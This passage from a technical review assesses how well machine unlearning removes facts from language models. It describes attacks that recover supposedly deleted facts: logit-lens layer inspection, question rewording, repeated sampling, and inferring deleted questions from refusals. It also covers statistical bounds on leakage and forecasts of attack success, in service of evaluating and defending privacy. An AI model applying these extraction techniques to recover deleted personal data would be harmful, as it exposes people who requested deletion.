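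The retrained model also scores high, so NPO's leak@k of 0.745 does not mean that 74.5 percent of the deleted facts remain in the model. NPO scores only 12 points above the retrained model, and BLUR-NPO and LoUK score slightly below it. Individual facts can still leak without showing up in these totals.

More queries at first make the test better at detecting what a model has learned, but too many make it slightly worse. The gap between the original and retrained models widens from 12 points at one query to 28 at 32 queries. It then narrows to 26 points at 128, because the original model has few answers left to reveal while the retrained model keeps guessing more of them correctly.

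RULE scores 4 percent, far below the 62 percent for guessing. The method starts from an unlearned model, samples 20 replies to each question about a deleted fact, and includes the replies that reveal the answer in the material the model must forget. It then trains the model again and repeats the cycle three times. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat near-zero leakage as success. But a model that didn't know the answers would often guess them, so a model that almost never gives them is avoiding them, and that gap can reveal an answer.

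RULE's TOFU result also comes from an easy test. The researchers trained and tested RULE on the same questions, and the same scoring model selected the leaking replies and measured the final leakage. On the MUSE news articles, they trained RULE on newly written questions that did not overlap with the test. Its leakage, scored by how much of the true answer's wording appears in the reply, rose from 0.15 for one query to 0.68 for 128. BLUR-NPO rose from 0.12 to 0.79, NPO from 0.23 to 0.94, and the original model from 0.38 to 0.97. The two tests also used different models and forgetting objectives, so the overlap in questions may not explain the whole difference in RULE's results. But the MUSE result is probably a better guide to how RULE handles a question it was not trained on.

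Guessing affects the MUSE results too. When asked how many jobs Vodafone planned to cut, the retrained model gave the correct figure of 11,000 in at least one of 128 replies.

### The same average, different leaks

Suppose half of the deleted facts have a p_z of 0.1 and the other half have a p_z of 0.0001. After 128 queries per fact, practically all of the first half and about 1 percent of the second half have leaked, which is 51 percent overall. If every fact had the average p_z of 0.05, more than 99 percent would have leaked. The average number of queries needed to reveal a fact, about 5,000, is also misleading, because an attacker can find nearly half of the facts with 44 queries each.

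The TOFU results are similarly uneven. A single reply from the LoUK model leaks the answer 4.9 percent of the time. If that chance were the same for every question, 128 queries per question would reveal 99.8 percent of the answers, but they reveal only 60 percent. Many questions must therefore have a p_z far below the average.

Unevenness also explains why LoUK and BLUR-NPO switch rank as the number of queries grows. BLUR-NPO leaks more than twice as often in a single reply, but its leaks are concentrated on fewer questions. LoUK's smaller leaks are spread over more questions, and its leakage overtakes BLUR-NPO's somewhere between 64 and 128 queries. LoUK is therefore safer if the host allows ten queries, but BLUR-NPO may be safer if anyone can download the weights and sample without limit.

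Reisizadeh and colleagues report that rankings stay the same across almost all benchmarks and methods as k and the sampling settings change, and that they agree with greedy decoding. LoUK and BLUR-NPO are an exception. The gap between them at 128 queries is 5 points, much more than the variation between repeated runs. The researchers also summarise each model with a fitted curve,

leak@k ≈ 1 − (1 − leak@1)·k^(−γ)

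where a smaller γ means slower growth. For 128 queries, the curve predicts 0.52 for LoUK and 0.54 for BLUR-NPO, so it misses the change of order.

The retrained model, which never saw the data, is another exception. With greedy decoding, it reveals 8.3 percent of the answers, slightly less than BLUR-NPO's 9.5 percent. In single sampled replies, it reveals 16.8 percent, clearly more than BLUR-NPO's 11.1 percent.

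Sampling can greatly change how often individual questions leak while barely changing the average. After unlearning with NPO, 19 percent of the answers leaked under greedy decoding and 20.5 percent leaked in single sampled replies. The averages were close because two changes nearly cancelled out. Questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding now leaked in 10.7 percent of sampled replies, while those that had leaked did so in only 62.4 percent.

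### The dispute over less varied answers

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn sampled unlearned models repeatedly a year before leak@k. In one test, they used a Llama 2 model from which other researchers had tried to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter. With greedy decoding, the model answered none of the questions. Scholten and colleagues then sampled replies, counted how many contained the right keyword, and calculated an upper limit on the chance that the next reply would leak. That limit was above 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions. The true chance may be much lower, and drawing fewer samples raises the limit, but some of the sampled replies did contain correct answers.

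They also summarised the leakage scores for each question as the mean plus twice the standard deviation, to account for replies that leak much more than average. Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this describes single replies and doesn't show how the risk grows when an attacker keeps asking. The objection is fair for the summary score, but if each reply either leaks or doesn't, a tester can use the underlying samples to estimate p_z for each question and calculate the chance of a leak in k queries. The information is lost only when the tester averages p_z over the questions first.

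To reduce leaks, Scholten and colleagues added an entropy penalty to NPO. The penalty trains the model to give less varied answers to questions about the deleted data, while an opposite term encourages variety on the data the model should keep. They also set the temperature to zero whenever the model's average confidence in its reply passes a threshold. In their tests on TOFU, the spread of leakage scores shrank towards zero as the penalty grew.

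Reisizadeh and colleagues found no such benefit. In their test, NPO with the entropy penalty leaked slightly more than NPO alone. Leakage rose from 0.246 with one query to 0.764 with 128 when the penalty was used, and from 0.206 to 0.745 without it. They also argue that unlearning should preserve variety while ensuring the model never produces the sensitive answer.

However, they tested only part of the method. The objective they describe includes the penalty but not the opposite term for retained data, and they do not mention the temperature rule. They also used a different model from Scholten and colleagues and scored meaning instead of word overlap. Their result is good evidence that the penalty alone doesn't reliably prevent leaks, but it doesn't show whether the full method works. Scholten and colleagues have better evidence on variety. They measured it on questions about real authors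 and world facts, and found that it was higher with the opposite term than with ordinary NPO.

Making answers less varied protects mainly against an attacker who has to sample. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer but doesn't change how tokens rank by probability, so an attacker who can read the probabilities needs no more guesses than before. The entropy penalty changes the model's weights and could also change the ranking, but it rewards confidence in any answer, including the deleted one.

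## What can an attacker recover with a short list of candidates?

Whether attackers rank a model's answers or sample its replies, they end up with a list of candidates. Patil and colleagues made the length of that list part of their definition of deletion. The attacker starts with the question and draws B candidates from the model, and the deletion has failed if the true answer is among them. They call B the attack budget. Over many facts, the score is

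AttackSuccess@B = (number of facts whose answer is among the B candidates) / (number of facts)

If the candidates are all different, this is success within k guesses, with k = B.

### Three arguments for a budget

Patil and colleagues give three reasons to count a short list of B candidates as a leak. The attacker may be able to check the candidates one by one, as with passwords, or may act on all of them at once. The "attacker" may also be the data owner or a regulator, who already knows the answer and objects that the list reliably contains it. All three reasons imply that a single attempt is too weak a test, but they lead to different values of B.

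For password-like guesses, the limit might be three at a cash machine or 100 under NIST's password standard. For an attacker who acts on every candidate, B depends on how much effort each action takes. Emailing 2,000 addresses is hardly more work than emailing 20, but an attacker who plans to go to a person's home may give up after trying three addresses.

A data owner who demands deletion sets no limit on the number of guesses. Patil and colleagues describe a person who asks a developer to delete their work address, then learns of a method that reliably produces a list of B addresses containing it. How much such a list reveals depends on how many answers are plausible. A list of 20 reveals nothing about a person's blood type, but even a list of 1,000 would be a serious leak for a phone number. An owner who has the weights doesn't need a cut-off, since they can look up where the true answer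 ranks. Patil and colleagues omit this third argument, about the data owner, from their conference slides.

Most of their experiments use a budget of 20, which is a convention and doesn't follow from any of the three arguments. A reader concerned about a particular attacker needs the success rate at that attacker's limit.

### Where the candidates come from

The main experiments used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. It computes each token in 28 steps, called layers, and each layer updates the hidden state and passes it to the next. Normally the model converts only the last hidden state into token probabilities. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, so anyone with the weights can see which tokens would be most probable if the model stopped there.

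Patil and colleagues often found a deleted answer among the most probable tokens in the middle layers, although it was no longer among them in the final layer. For example, after an edit removes "Spain" from the output for the prompt "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in", "Spain" still ranks near the top in some middle layers, next to "Madrid" and "Catalonia". One attack collects the top few tokens from several layers. Another collects the tokens whose probability changes most from one layer to the next, because the probability of a suppressed answer has to rise and then fall.

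A third attack does not require access to the model's weights. The attacker rewords the question and samples several replies to each version, since an edit made for one wording may not cover the others.

A budget of 20 usually yields fewer than 20 different guesses. The best version of the first attack took four tokens from each of five neighbouring layers, which tend to rank the same tokens highly. The rewording attack drew five replies to each of four questions, and replies can repeat, so its budget counts queries rather than different guesses. Some candidates are words such as "the", which no attacker would try.

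### What 20 candidates recovered

The facts came from two public collections. CounterFact contains sentences to complete, and zsRE contains short questions and answers based on Wikipedia. Patil and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J already knew and that had single-token answers, which left 587 from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE. They deleted each fact separately, so the results don't show what happens when a developer deletes thousands of facts from one model.

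To delete the facts, they used ROME, which changes the weights in one layer, and MEMIT, which spreads the change over several. The standard edit trained the model to answer with the word "dummy". With ROME on CounterFact, it achieved 99.6 percent of the possible increase in the probability of "dummy", which is the usual measure of success.

Yet an attacker who looked at changes between the model's layers recovered 18 percent of these facts with a single candidate and 38 percent with 20. Nearly half of the successes therefore needed no list, only a look inside the model instead of at its output, and a yes-or-no test that looked in the same place would have caught them. Beyond 20 candidates, the success rate hardly rose. The conference slides give the 38 percent for a budget of 10, but the paper's detailed results are for 20. An attacker who reworded the question recovered up to 29 percent.

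Patil and colleagues also designed defences, of which Max-Entropy was the most effective in these tests. It makes the token probabilities in selected layers as even as possible for the question about the deleted fact, so that no answer stands out. The table gives the share of facts recovered with a budget of 20. The white-box column shows whichever of the two layer attacks did better.

| Facts and editing method | Deletion aim | White-box | Rewording |
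|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, ROME | "dummy" | 38% | 29% |
| CounterFact, ROME | Max-Entropy | 2% | 28% |
| CounterFact, MEMIT | "dummy" | 73% | 49% |
| CounterFact, MEMIT | Max-Entropy | 39% | 51% |
| zsRE, ROME | "dummy" | 59% | 13% |
| zsRE, ROME | Max-Entropy | 3% | 19% |
| zsRE, MEMIT | "dummy" | 89% | 29% |
| zsRE, MEMIT | Max-Entropy | 40% | 30% |

The fall from 38 to 2 percent is the paper's best-known result for a defence, but it holds only for ROME. With MEMIT, the same defence left about 40 percent of the facts recoverable. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that MEMIT's edits may have been weaker, since they also did less damage to the model's other knowledge.

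Despite the low figure, even ROME gives little protection against someone who has downloaded the weights. That person can also reword questions, and rewording still recovered 28 percent of the CounterFact facts. Patil and colleagues tried to prevent this by including reworded questions in the edit, but it worked only when the attacker used exactly the same rewordings. A more aggressive edit reduced the leaks, but accuracy on closely related facts fell by 28 percentage points.

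Teaching the model a false answer was the worst choice for CounterFact. After such edits, the layer attacks found the true answer more than 98 percent of the time, whichever editing method was used. The model gave the new answer when asked, but its middle layers still ranked the old one near the top.

### Answers an attacker could guess anyway

Twenty tokens picked at random from GPT-J's vocabulary of about 50,000 would include the right one 0.04 percent of the time. Luck therefore doesn't explain these results, but educated guessing might explain some of them. An attacker could guess without the model that a university with Madrid in its name is in Spain, and a list of 20 countries would contain the answer to many questions about places.

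Patil and colleagues report no reference model or other estimate of what an attacker could guess without the edited model. Retraining GPT-J without each fact would have been impractical. A more practical control would have been to list the 20 most common answers to questions of the same kind and count how often the true answer was among them. The 2 percent under the Max-Entropy defence can't serve as this baseline, because evening out the probabilities removes sensible guesses along with the deleted answer.

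Another problem with the rewording attack is how the researchers produced the new questions. They gave a paraphrasing model the full sentence, including the true answer, and then cut the answer off the end. In their illustration, "is in" becomes "is located in the country of", which rules out Madrid and Catalonia. An attacker who wants to know the country could write that without knowing the answer. But the procedure may also have produced helpful wordings that someone who didn't know the answer would not have found, so the 29 percent could be too high.

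Comparisons between defences are more reliable than the rates themselves, because each defence was tested on the same facts, which were just as easy to guess each time. The study gives good evidence that an edit can change a model's output but leave the answer readable in its layers. It doesn't show how many of the recovered answers came from the model rather than from guessing.

### Secrets longer than one token

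Phone numbers and email addresses usually span several tokens, so the attacker also has to find the right combination. If an attacker has 20 candidates for each of five tokens, there are 3.2 million ways to combine them. Even when every correct token is among its 20 candidates, the attacker may need far more than 20 guesses to recover the secret.

Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2025), in *REVS*, applied the approach to secrets of this kind. They tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-J on real email and web addresses and invented social security numbers. Their deletion method finds the few neurons most responsible for a sensitive token and edits them so that the model ranks the token lower.

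The candidate lists in *REVS* are also much longer. An attacker takes the top 100 tokens from each layer, which could mean 3,200 entries for the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, many of them repeats. The score is an average rank, with every rank beyond 100 counted as 100, so a high score means that the sensitive tokens were harder to recover. On the social security numbers in Llama 3, the two layer defences that Patil and colleagues had proposed scored only 13.6 and 8.6 out of 100, although they had worked on single-word facts in GPT-J.

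Like the average number of guesses, this score doesn't show how often a short list succeeds. A score of about 50 could mean that every token ranks 50th, or that half of them rank first and the rest below 100th. One advantage of the cap is that a method gains nothing by pushing a token from 101st place to the bottom, where an attacker could identify it by its position. However, the cap also prevents the score from showing whether a method has done this.

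### Questions about pictures

Some models answer questions about images, which gives the attacker a second input to vary. In *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025) built UnLOK-VQA, a benchmark of 500 items, each with a picture, a question and a one-token answer. They deleted the answers from LLaVA-1.5, an open model with seven billion parameters, and again allowed the attacker 20 candidates.

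After an edit that lowered the probability of the true answer, altering the picture recovered 32 percent of the answers, rewording the question recovered 39 percent, and doing both recovered 45.5 percent. Collecting the top tokens from the middle layers recovered 30 percent, or 41 percent when the attacker first trained the edited model a little more on unrelated data.

The best defence, Head Projection, trains the model to keep the deleted answer out of the top tokens in selected layers. It cut the success rate of the combined attack on picture and question to 15.7 percent, and that of the attack on the top tokens to 3.6 percent. But it was built against the top-token attack, and the attack that looks at changes between layers still recovered 13.3 percent of the answers. Max-Entropy, the better defence for GPT-J with ROME, left 43 percent of the answers exposed to the combined attack. The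 defence that does best on one model may therefore not do best on another.

Guessing is an even bigger problem here than in the earlier study, because some of the answers are visible in the images. One item shows a cat in a suitcase and asks what problem the owner would have taking the suitcase on a plane, and the answer is "cat". Another shows a forest and asks what kind of habitat it is. A model that had learned nothing about these pictures could answer by looking at them, and the benchmark has no control for this.

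For the combined attack, Patil, Sung and colleagues also used new pictures from an image generator, with prompts that included the true answer. An attacker still looking for the answer couldn't have written those prompts. This probably made little difference to the attacks that altered only the picture, because adding visual noise to the original recovered 29.6 percent, compared with 32 percent for the generated pictures.

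### Finding the deleted question

In all these tests, the attacker already has the question. That is realistic for someone who wants a particular person's phone number, but an attacker who wants to know what a developer has chosen to hide must first find out what to ask.

*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's refusals can reveal which facts were deleted. It studies methods that suppress deleted facts and lead the model to refuse questions about them. The attacker sees only the model's replies, but has a collection of questions that the model is still supposed to answer. The attacker recombines names and typical question forms from this collection and looks for unusual refusals. An automated search concentrates on the names and questions that have drawn the most informative refusals so far.

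The researchers tested three small models on the TOFU, DUSK and PISTOL benchmarks. In each run they deleted facts about one name or, in PISTOL, about the relation between two names.

| Benchmark | Combinations of names and questions | Queries allowed | Deleted questions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 1,278 | 500 | 86% |
| PISTOL | 18,216 | 1,000 | 95% |
| TOFU | 804,138 | 5,000 | 87% |

The search identified the deleted name or pair in every run. For TOFU, it picked one name out of 223, so the attacker learned log₂ 223, or 7.8 bits, from the refusals.

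The number of combinations for TOFU makes the task look harder than it was, because it includes 3,606 question forms, many of which are rewordings of the same question. Au and colleagues merged the duplicates and kept 30 short factual questions, which leaves 6,690 combinations, not many more than the 5,000 queries allowed. Without the merging, the search still found the name every time in both Llama models, but only half the time in Gemma 7B.

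The standard for recovery was also loose, because a language model judged only whether a reconstructed question had the same topic as a deleted one. Between 32 and 42 percent of the reconstructed questions were false alarms.

A model's replies can reveal nothing of a deleted answer and still reveal which question was deleted. After unlearning with negative preference optimization on PISTOL, the replies shared no words with the deleted answers, yet the search recovered 96 percent of the deleted questions. This matters when the question itself is sensitive. For example, if a medical assistant refuses to discuss one patient's HIV treatment but answers similar questions about other patients, the refusal suggests that there was something to hide. Counting guesses at the answer would miss this leak.

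An attacker who also wants the answers could draw 20 candidates for each of TOFU's 6,690 combinations, or about 134,000 in total. Finding the right questions first would reduce this to 20 candidates for each of those questions, plus the queries spent finding them.

The method works only if the deleted name appears in the questions the attacker already has and the model reacts to it noticeably. When the researchers deleted two names at once, the search always ranked both at the top but sometimes returned the wrong number of names, as it did in five of nine runs with one pair of TOFU authors. Au and colleagues suggest that developers make questions about deleted content indistinguishable from ordinary ones, and doubt that varying the wording of refusals would be enough, but they did not test a defence.

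### The models behind these results

The four studies tested open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters: GPT-2 XL (2019), GPT-J (2021), Llama 2 and LLaVA-1.5 (2023), and Llama 3 and Gemma (2024). None tested a later generation, or a model that reasons at length before it answers.

Their results don't show whether larger models generally leak more or less. Patil, Sung and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 leaked less than the 7-billion one, and suggested that scale might make deletion more robust. In the 2024 study, however, rewording the question recovered more facts from the larger models. After ROME edits that cut the probability of the true answer by at least 97 percent on average, it recovered 6 percent of the facts from GPT-2 XL, 23 percent from GPT-J and 51 percent from Llama 2 7B. These three models differ in much more than size, and the LLaVA comparison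 covers only two sizes and one deletion method. To find out how much a current model leaks, a developer has to run the attacks on that model.

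## How sure can a tester be that more guesses would not find the answer?

If an attack reaches a deleted fact on the 40th guess, the tester knows that 40 guesses are enough, but a better attacker might need only five. A measured guess number is therefore an upper bound on what the best attacker needs, and a measured success rate is a lower bound on what that attacker achieves. Carlini and colleagues, whose exposure metric counts guesses in the order the model ranks them, acknowledge that a better order may exist.

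Even the best password-cracking tools can miss many passwords that an ideal attacker would find with the same number of guesses. *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* (Blocki and Liu, 2021) compared these tools with an attacker who knows how common every password is. With about 8.4 million guesses per account, no tool found more than 14 percent of the passwords from 000webhost, a web-hosting service, while the ideal attacker would find at least 39 percent.

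Blocki and Liu put a lower bound on an ideal password attacker's success without knowing the ideal order of guesses. In their simplest method, they split a sample of passwords at random, list the most common ones in the first part, and count how many passwords in the second part are on the list. An ideal attacker with the same number of guesses would do at least as well as the list, so the count, minus a small allowance for sampling error, is the lower bound. Researchers often try to allow for better attackers by counting a password as found if any of several tools finds it, but Blocki and Liu found that even this can greatly underestimate the risk.

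That calculation doesn't work for a deleted phone number, because many people don't share the same number. A tester can still run several attacks and keep the lowest guess number for each fact. This exaggerates the danger only slightly, because an attacker who doesn't know which of four attacks will work best can take one guess from each in turn and will need at most four times that number, or 2 bits more.

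### Finding nothing in 200 samples

When an attack consists of sampling replies, the tester can calculate how easily luck could explain a failure. With a chance of p per query, n independent samples all miss the fact with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the largest p for which this still happens 5 percent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n. For 200 samples it is 1.5 percent. A tester who sees no leak in 200 replies can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, only that the chance per query is no higher than 1.5 percent. At that rate, an attacker would get the fact within 128 queries 85 percent of the time.

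| Samples without a leak | Highest plausible chance per query | Success within 128 queries at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 85% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 31% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 12% |
| 7,500 | 0.04% | 5% |

To be 95 percent confident that an attacker's chance of success is below 5 percent, a tester needs about 58 times as many samples as the attacker has queries.

This limit matters for leak@k, which Reisizadeh and colleagues estimate from 200 replies per question. Their averages over 400 questions are much more reliable than the result for any one question, because errors in both directions largely cancel. But someone who has asked for their address to be deleted cares about that one fact, and an estimate of zero is weak evidence that more guesses would not reveal it.

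Scholten and colleagues use a more general form of this limit, the Clopper-Pearson limit, which also covers tests that find some leaks. One leak in 200 replies gives a limit of 2.35 percent. They use another bound for replies that reveal part of an answer. The chance that a reply reveals more than a given share of the answer is at most the observed frequency of such replies plus √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), where n is the number of replies and α is the accepted risk of error. This bound holds for every share at once, but it is looser, at 8.7 percent after 200 replies that reveal nothing.

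The limit of 1.5 percent applies to one question chosen in advance. If 400 facts each leaked in 1.5 percent of replies, about 20 of them would show no leak in 200 samples, and a tester might wrongly judge those 20 safe. To be 95 percent confident that the limits for all 400 questions hold at once, the tester can divide the 5 percent risk by 400, which raises the limit for a question with no leaks to 4.4 percent.

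The calculation also assumes that the attacker uses the tester's prompt and sampling settings, but anyone with the weights can raise a low top-p. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds hold only for fixed prompts.

### Calculating the probability directly

A tester who can read the model's probabilities can instead use Hayes and colleagues' shortcut to calculate the chance of an exact answer. The result has no sampling error, however rare the answer is. With sampling, a tester would need about three billion replies to establish that an answer's chance is below one in a billion.

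A calculated probability covers only one wording. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to measure how likely a prompt is to draw out a piece of information. The first calculates the probability of one complete sentence. The second calculates the probability of the key word, given the words before it. This takes just as little compute but assumes that the attacker can write the start of the reply. The third samples many replies and counts those that contain the key word anywhere. It comes closest to what a tester wants to know but takes far more compute.

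The calculated probability of one wording is a minimum for the chance that the fact leaks, because every other wording adds to it. Samples without a leak give a maximum, at the chosen level of confidence. If the calculated probability is one in a billion and 200 samples show no leak, the true chance could be anywhere from one in a billion to 1.5 percent. The tester can narrow this range by adding the probabilities of more wordings or drawing more samples.

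*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies a related problem in which the prompt varies instead of the reply. Parulekar and Liu estimate how often a random prompt makes a particular token the model's first choice, when the true frequency is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Earlier methods that searched for such prompts often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which a tester could mistake for safety.

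Parulekar and Liu's own method works on the model's hidden states. It keeps the states that come closest to producing the token, generates similar ones, and repeats with a higher threshold. If each round keeps half the states, 30 rounds reach events with a probability of about one in a billion. The new states come from a fitted model of what hidden states usually look like, so a poor fit biases the estimate. The method was tested only on small models with one, two or four layers. An alternative method tended to overestimate the probability of rare events, which Parulekar and Liu suggest may be preferable when missing a real failure is worse than raising a false alarm. Missing a failure is usually worse in a test of deletion.

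### Extending a curve

Testers who can't collect enough samples can fit a curve to a small test and extend it, but the result can be wrong. Password researchers often fit Zipf's law, a formula that relates how common a password is to its rank. Blocki and Liu show that, for some large numbers of guesses, the fitted curve overestimated the ideal attacker's success by at least 12 percent.

When a planted number is more probable than every alternative in a random sample, a tester can't tell from the sample how many of the remaining alternatives rank above it. Carlini and colleagues estimate this by measuring, in bits, how improbable each sampled alternative is under the model. They then fit a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, to those measurements. The area under the curve beyond the planted number gives its estimated exposure, the number of bits by which the model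 shortens the search. The method assumes that the curve is accurate even in its extreme tail.

In one experiment, the curve almost perfectly matched a plot of all one billion nine-digit numbers. A standard statistical test on a million samples also found no significant difference, but a test of that size detects only gaps of more than about 0.1 percent, which is a million places in a ranking of a billion candidates. It can't show whether a secret ranks third or 300,000th. The extraction results are a better check. The search for the planted number began to succeed only at estimated exposures slightly above the true maximum, so the estimates near the top were roughly right, though probably too high by one bit or more.

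Reisizadeh and colleagues extrapolate leak@k to larger numbers of queries with a formula that assumes each doubling of queries reduces the share of facts still hidden by the same factor. The published figures for the LoUK model do not fit this assumption. In the fitted curve, the hidden share falls by 9 percent with every doubling, but it actually fell by 3 percent between one query and two, and by 23 percent between 64 and 128. For 1,024 queries, the formula predicts that 64 percent of the answers will leak. If the hidden share kept falling by 23 percent per doubling, 82 percent would leak.

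The formula has some theoretical support. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, study repeated attempts to make a model answer requests it should refuse. They assume that the chance of success per attempt varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. From this they prove that after many attempts, N, the share of requests that have never succeeded is close to

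C · N^(−α)

where C is a constant. This has the same shape as the leak@k formula. The exponent α depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero, and the more there are, the more slowly success grows. The result holds only approximately when N is small, whereas the leak@k formula forces the curve through the result for a single query.

Feng and colleagues instead extrapolate from the largest number of attempts they have measured. Suppose 100 attempts per fact have revealed 60 percent of the deleted facts, and α is 0.3. The share still hidden after 1,000 attempts should then be 40 percent × (100/1,000)^0.3, or 20 percent, so 80 percent would have leaked. In their tests on refused requests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

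How the tester estimates α also matters. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise the common practice of drawing a straight line through success rates on logarithmic scales. The points on the line all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much less certain than others. A pattern that dominates the first few attempts may also disappear later. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the beta distribution to the raw counts of successes and failures for each problem, and spend more of the samples on problems where success is rare. Using 10,000 samples in total, they predicted success rates much more accurately than earlier methods, when checked against 10,000 samples per problem.

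Neither group tested deleted facts. The beta distribution gives no fact a zero chance of leaking, so it implies that every fact leaks eventually. But some deleted facts may really be gone, and sampling settings can make others impossible to produce, as they did for most of the Enron emails. The beta distribution would therefore overestimate the leak from such a model at very large numbers of queries.

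An attacker may try 100,000 different wordings of a question, and the most successful one matters most. Jones and colleagues estimate how successful it would be from a small test. For each prompt in the test, they measure the probability p that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line that relates the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Drawing on the statistics of extreme values, they assume that the line continues beyond the tested prompts. Under this assumption, the logarithm of the best prompt's probability shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

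Suppose the best of 100 prompts reveals a deleted fact with probability 10⁻⁶, and the best of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 10,000 should succeed 0.2 percent of the time and the best of 100,000 about 1.7 percent, although no prompt in the test came close to either rate.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on Claude models from 2024, mostly using the probability of one specific harmful output. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for the best of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72 percent were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies, they correctly predicted three times out of four whether the best prompt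 would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts assume that later prompts resemble those in the test and that attackers don't learn from their failures. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt and that the ten highest scores depend partly on luck. An attacker who refines the most promising wording of a question will probably need far fewer attempts than forecast.

### From 100 attempts to 10,000

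A small test can be misleading when the attacker searches for good prompts, as a study of image generators shows. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) took three versions of the image model SD-Turbo, each changed by a different method to stop it producing sexual images. They attacked each version with automated searches for prompts that would bring the images back, allowing 100, 1,000 or 10,000 queries and repeating every search with five random starting points.

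| Unlearning method | Success with 100 queries | Success with 10,000 queries | Best of five runs at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| UCE | 0% | 65% | 80% |
| TraSCE | 0% | 60% | 80% |

A tester who stopped at 100 queries would have rated the three models equally safe, but two of them failed most of the time with 10,000. The success rates were still rising at the end of the test, and the differences between runs had grown. Five runs are too few to give precise rates, but the change from zero to 60 percent or more is much too large to attribute to chance.

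Mansi and colleagues conclude that no practical number of attempts can rule out a leak, and propose a certified bound instead. An image model converts a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and generates the picture from that. The researchers find the direction in which embeddings change as a prompt becomes more closely related to the deleted concept. They then move the embeddings of about 600 known prompts by random distances along that direction. One classifier checks whether each new embedding still expresses the concept, and another checks whether the resulting picture shows it.

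The bound adds up everything that could hide a leak. With the original, unmodified SDXL-Turbo model and the concept of violence, it came to this:

| Part of the bound | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Embeddings that no longer clearly expressed the concept | 26.8 |
| Pictures in which the classifier found the concept | 15.8 |
| Measured error rate of the embedding classifier | 13.4 |
| Measured error rate of the picture classifier | 13.7 |
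| Allowance for sampling error | 4.0 |
| Total | 73.7 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives the allowance for sampling error. The probability that the true rate exceeds the measured one by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of trials. Keeping the allowance to 4 points at 99 percent confidence took about 138,000 embeddings and 12,000 pictures per concept.

Mansi and colleagues report that their bounds exceed attack success rates by 16.2 percent on average, and interpret the difference as leakage that the attacks missed. That conclusion doesn't follow, because an upper bound can also be high when the measurement is imprecise. In this example, the classifier had found violence in only 15.8 percent of the pictures.

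The bound also limits only the average rate at which the concept returns when embeddings move randomly along one direction from the chosen prompts. An attacker looks for the worst prompt, which can succeed more often than the bound. In 4 of 36 comparisons, an existing attack did better than the bound. In the largest case, an attack succeeded 50 percent of the time against a model with a bound of 43 percent. Mansi and colleagues explain that the successful prompts were mostly gibberish and therefore unrealistic, but an attacker running an automated search doesn't need the prompt to make sense.

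### Guarantees for facts in language models

The bound of Scholten and colleagues is a close counterpart for facts in language models. It is simpler because it needs no classifier for embeddings, but it covers only one prompt at a time. A tester could extend it by drawing rewordings at random from a large, defined pool and sampling one reply to each. If 3,000 replies contain no leak, the chance of a leak, averaged over the pool, is at most 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. One rewording in 1,000 could still reveal the fact every time, and an attacker who searches the pool would find it.

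A bound that holds for every possible attacker has to come from the deletion method. Some methods guarantee that the unlearned model is statistically close to one retrained without the data, in the same sense as differential privacy. If the guarantee has parameter ε, an attacker's chance of success within any given number of guesses is at most e^ε times what it would be with the retrained model. With an ε of 1, an attacker who would find a fact 2 percent of the time from the retrained model would find it at most 5.4 percent of the time from the unlearned one, whatever prompts or guessing order they used. Scholten and colleagues note that these methods require developers to prepare for deletion during training, which makes them particularly impractical for large language models that already exist.

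## Which leaks do guess counts catch or miss compared with other tests?

To find out which measure of leakage works best, researchers need models whose contents they already know. They can train some models with a set of facts and others without it, then check which measure consistently scores the models that hold the facts higher. A good measure should also be stable, so that a harmless change, such as storing the weights less precisely, doesn't reverse a finding that a deletion worked.

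### Measuring the measures

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared twelve measures in this way in *OpenUnlearning*. They trained 30 small Llama models on 400 TOFU questions about 20 fictional authors, and 30 more on similar material without those authors. Each measure's faithfulness is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen model trained on the facts above a randomly chosen model trained without them, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

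They then tested whether each measure's favourable results would last, using about 400 unlearned models produced by eight methods. They compressed the weights to 4 bits each and, separately, trained the models on the deleted facts again. A measure lost points if its leakage score rose after compression, or if retraining raised that score faster in the unlearned model than in a reference model. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so one weak component lowers it sharply.

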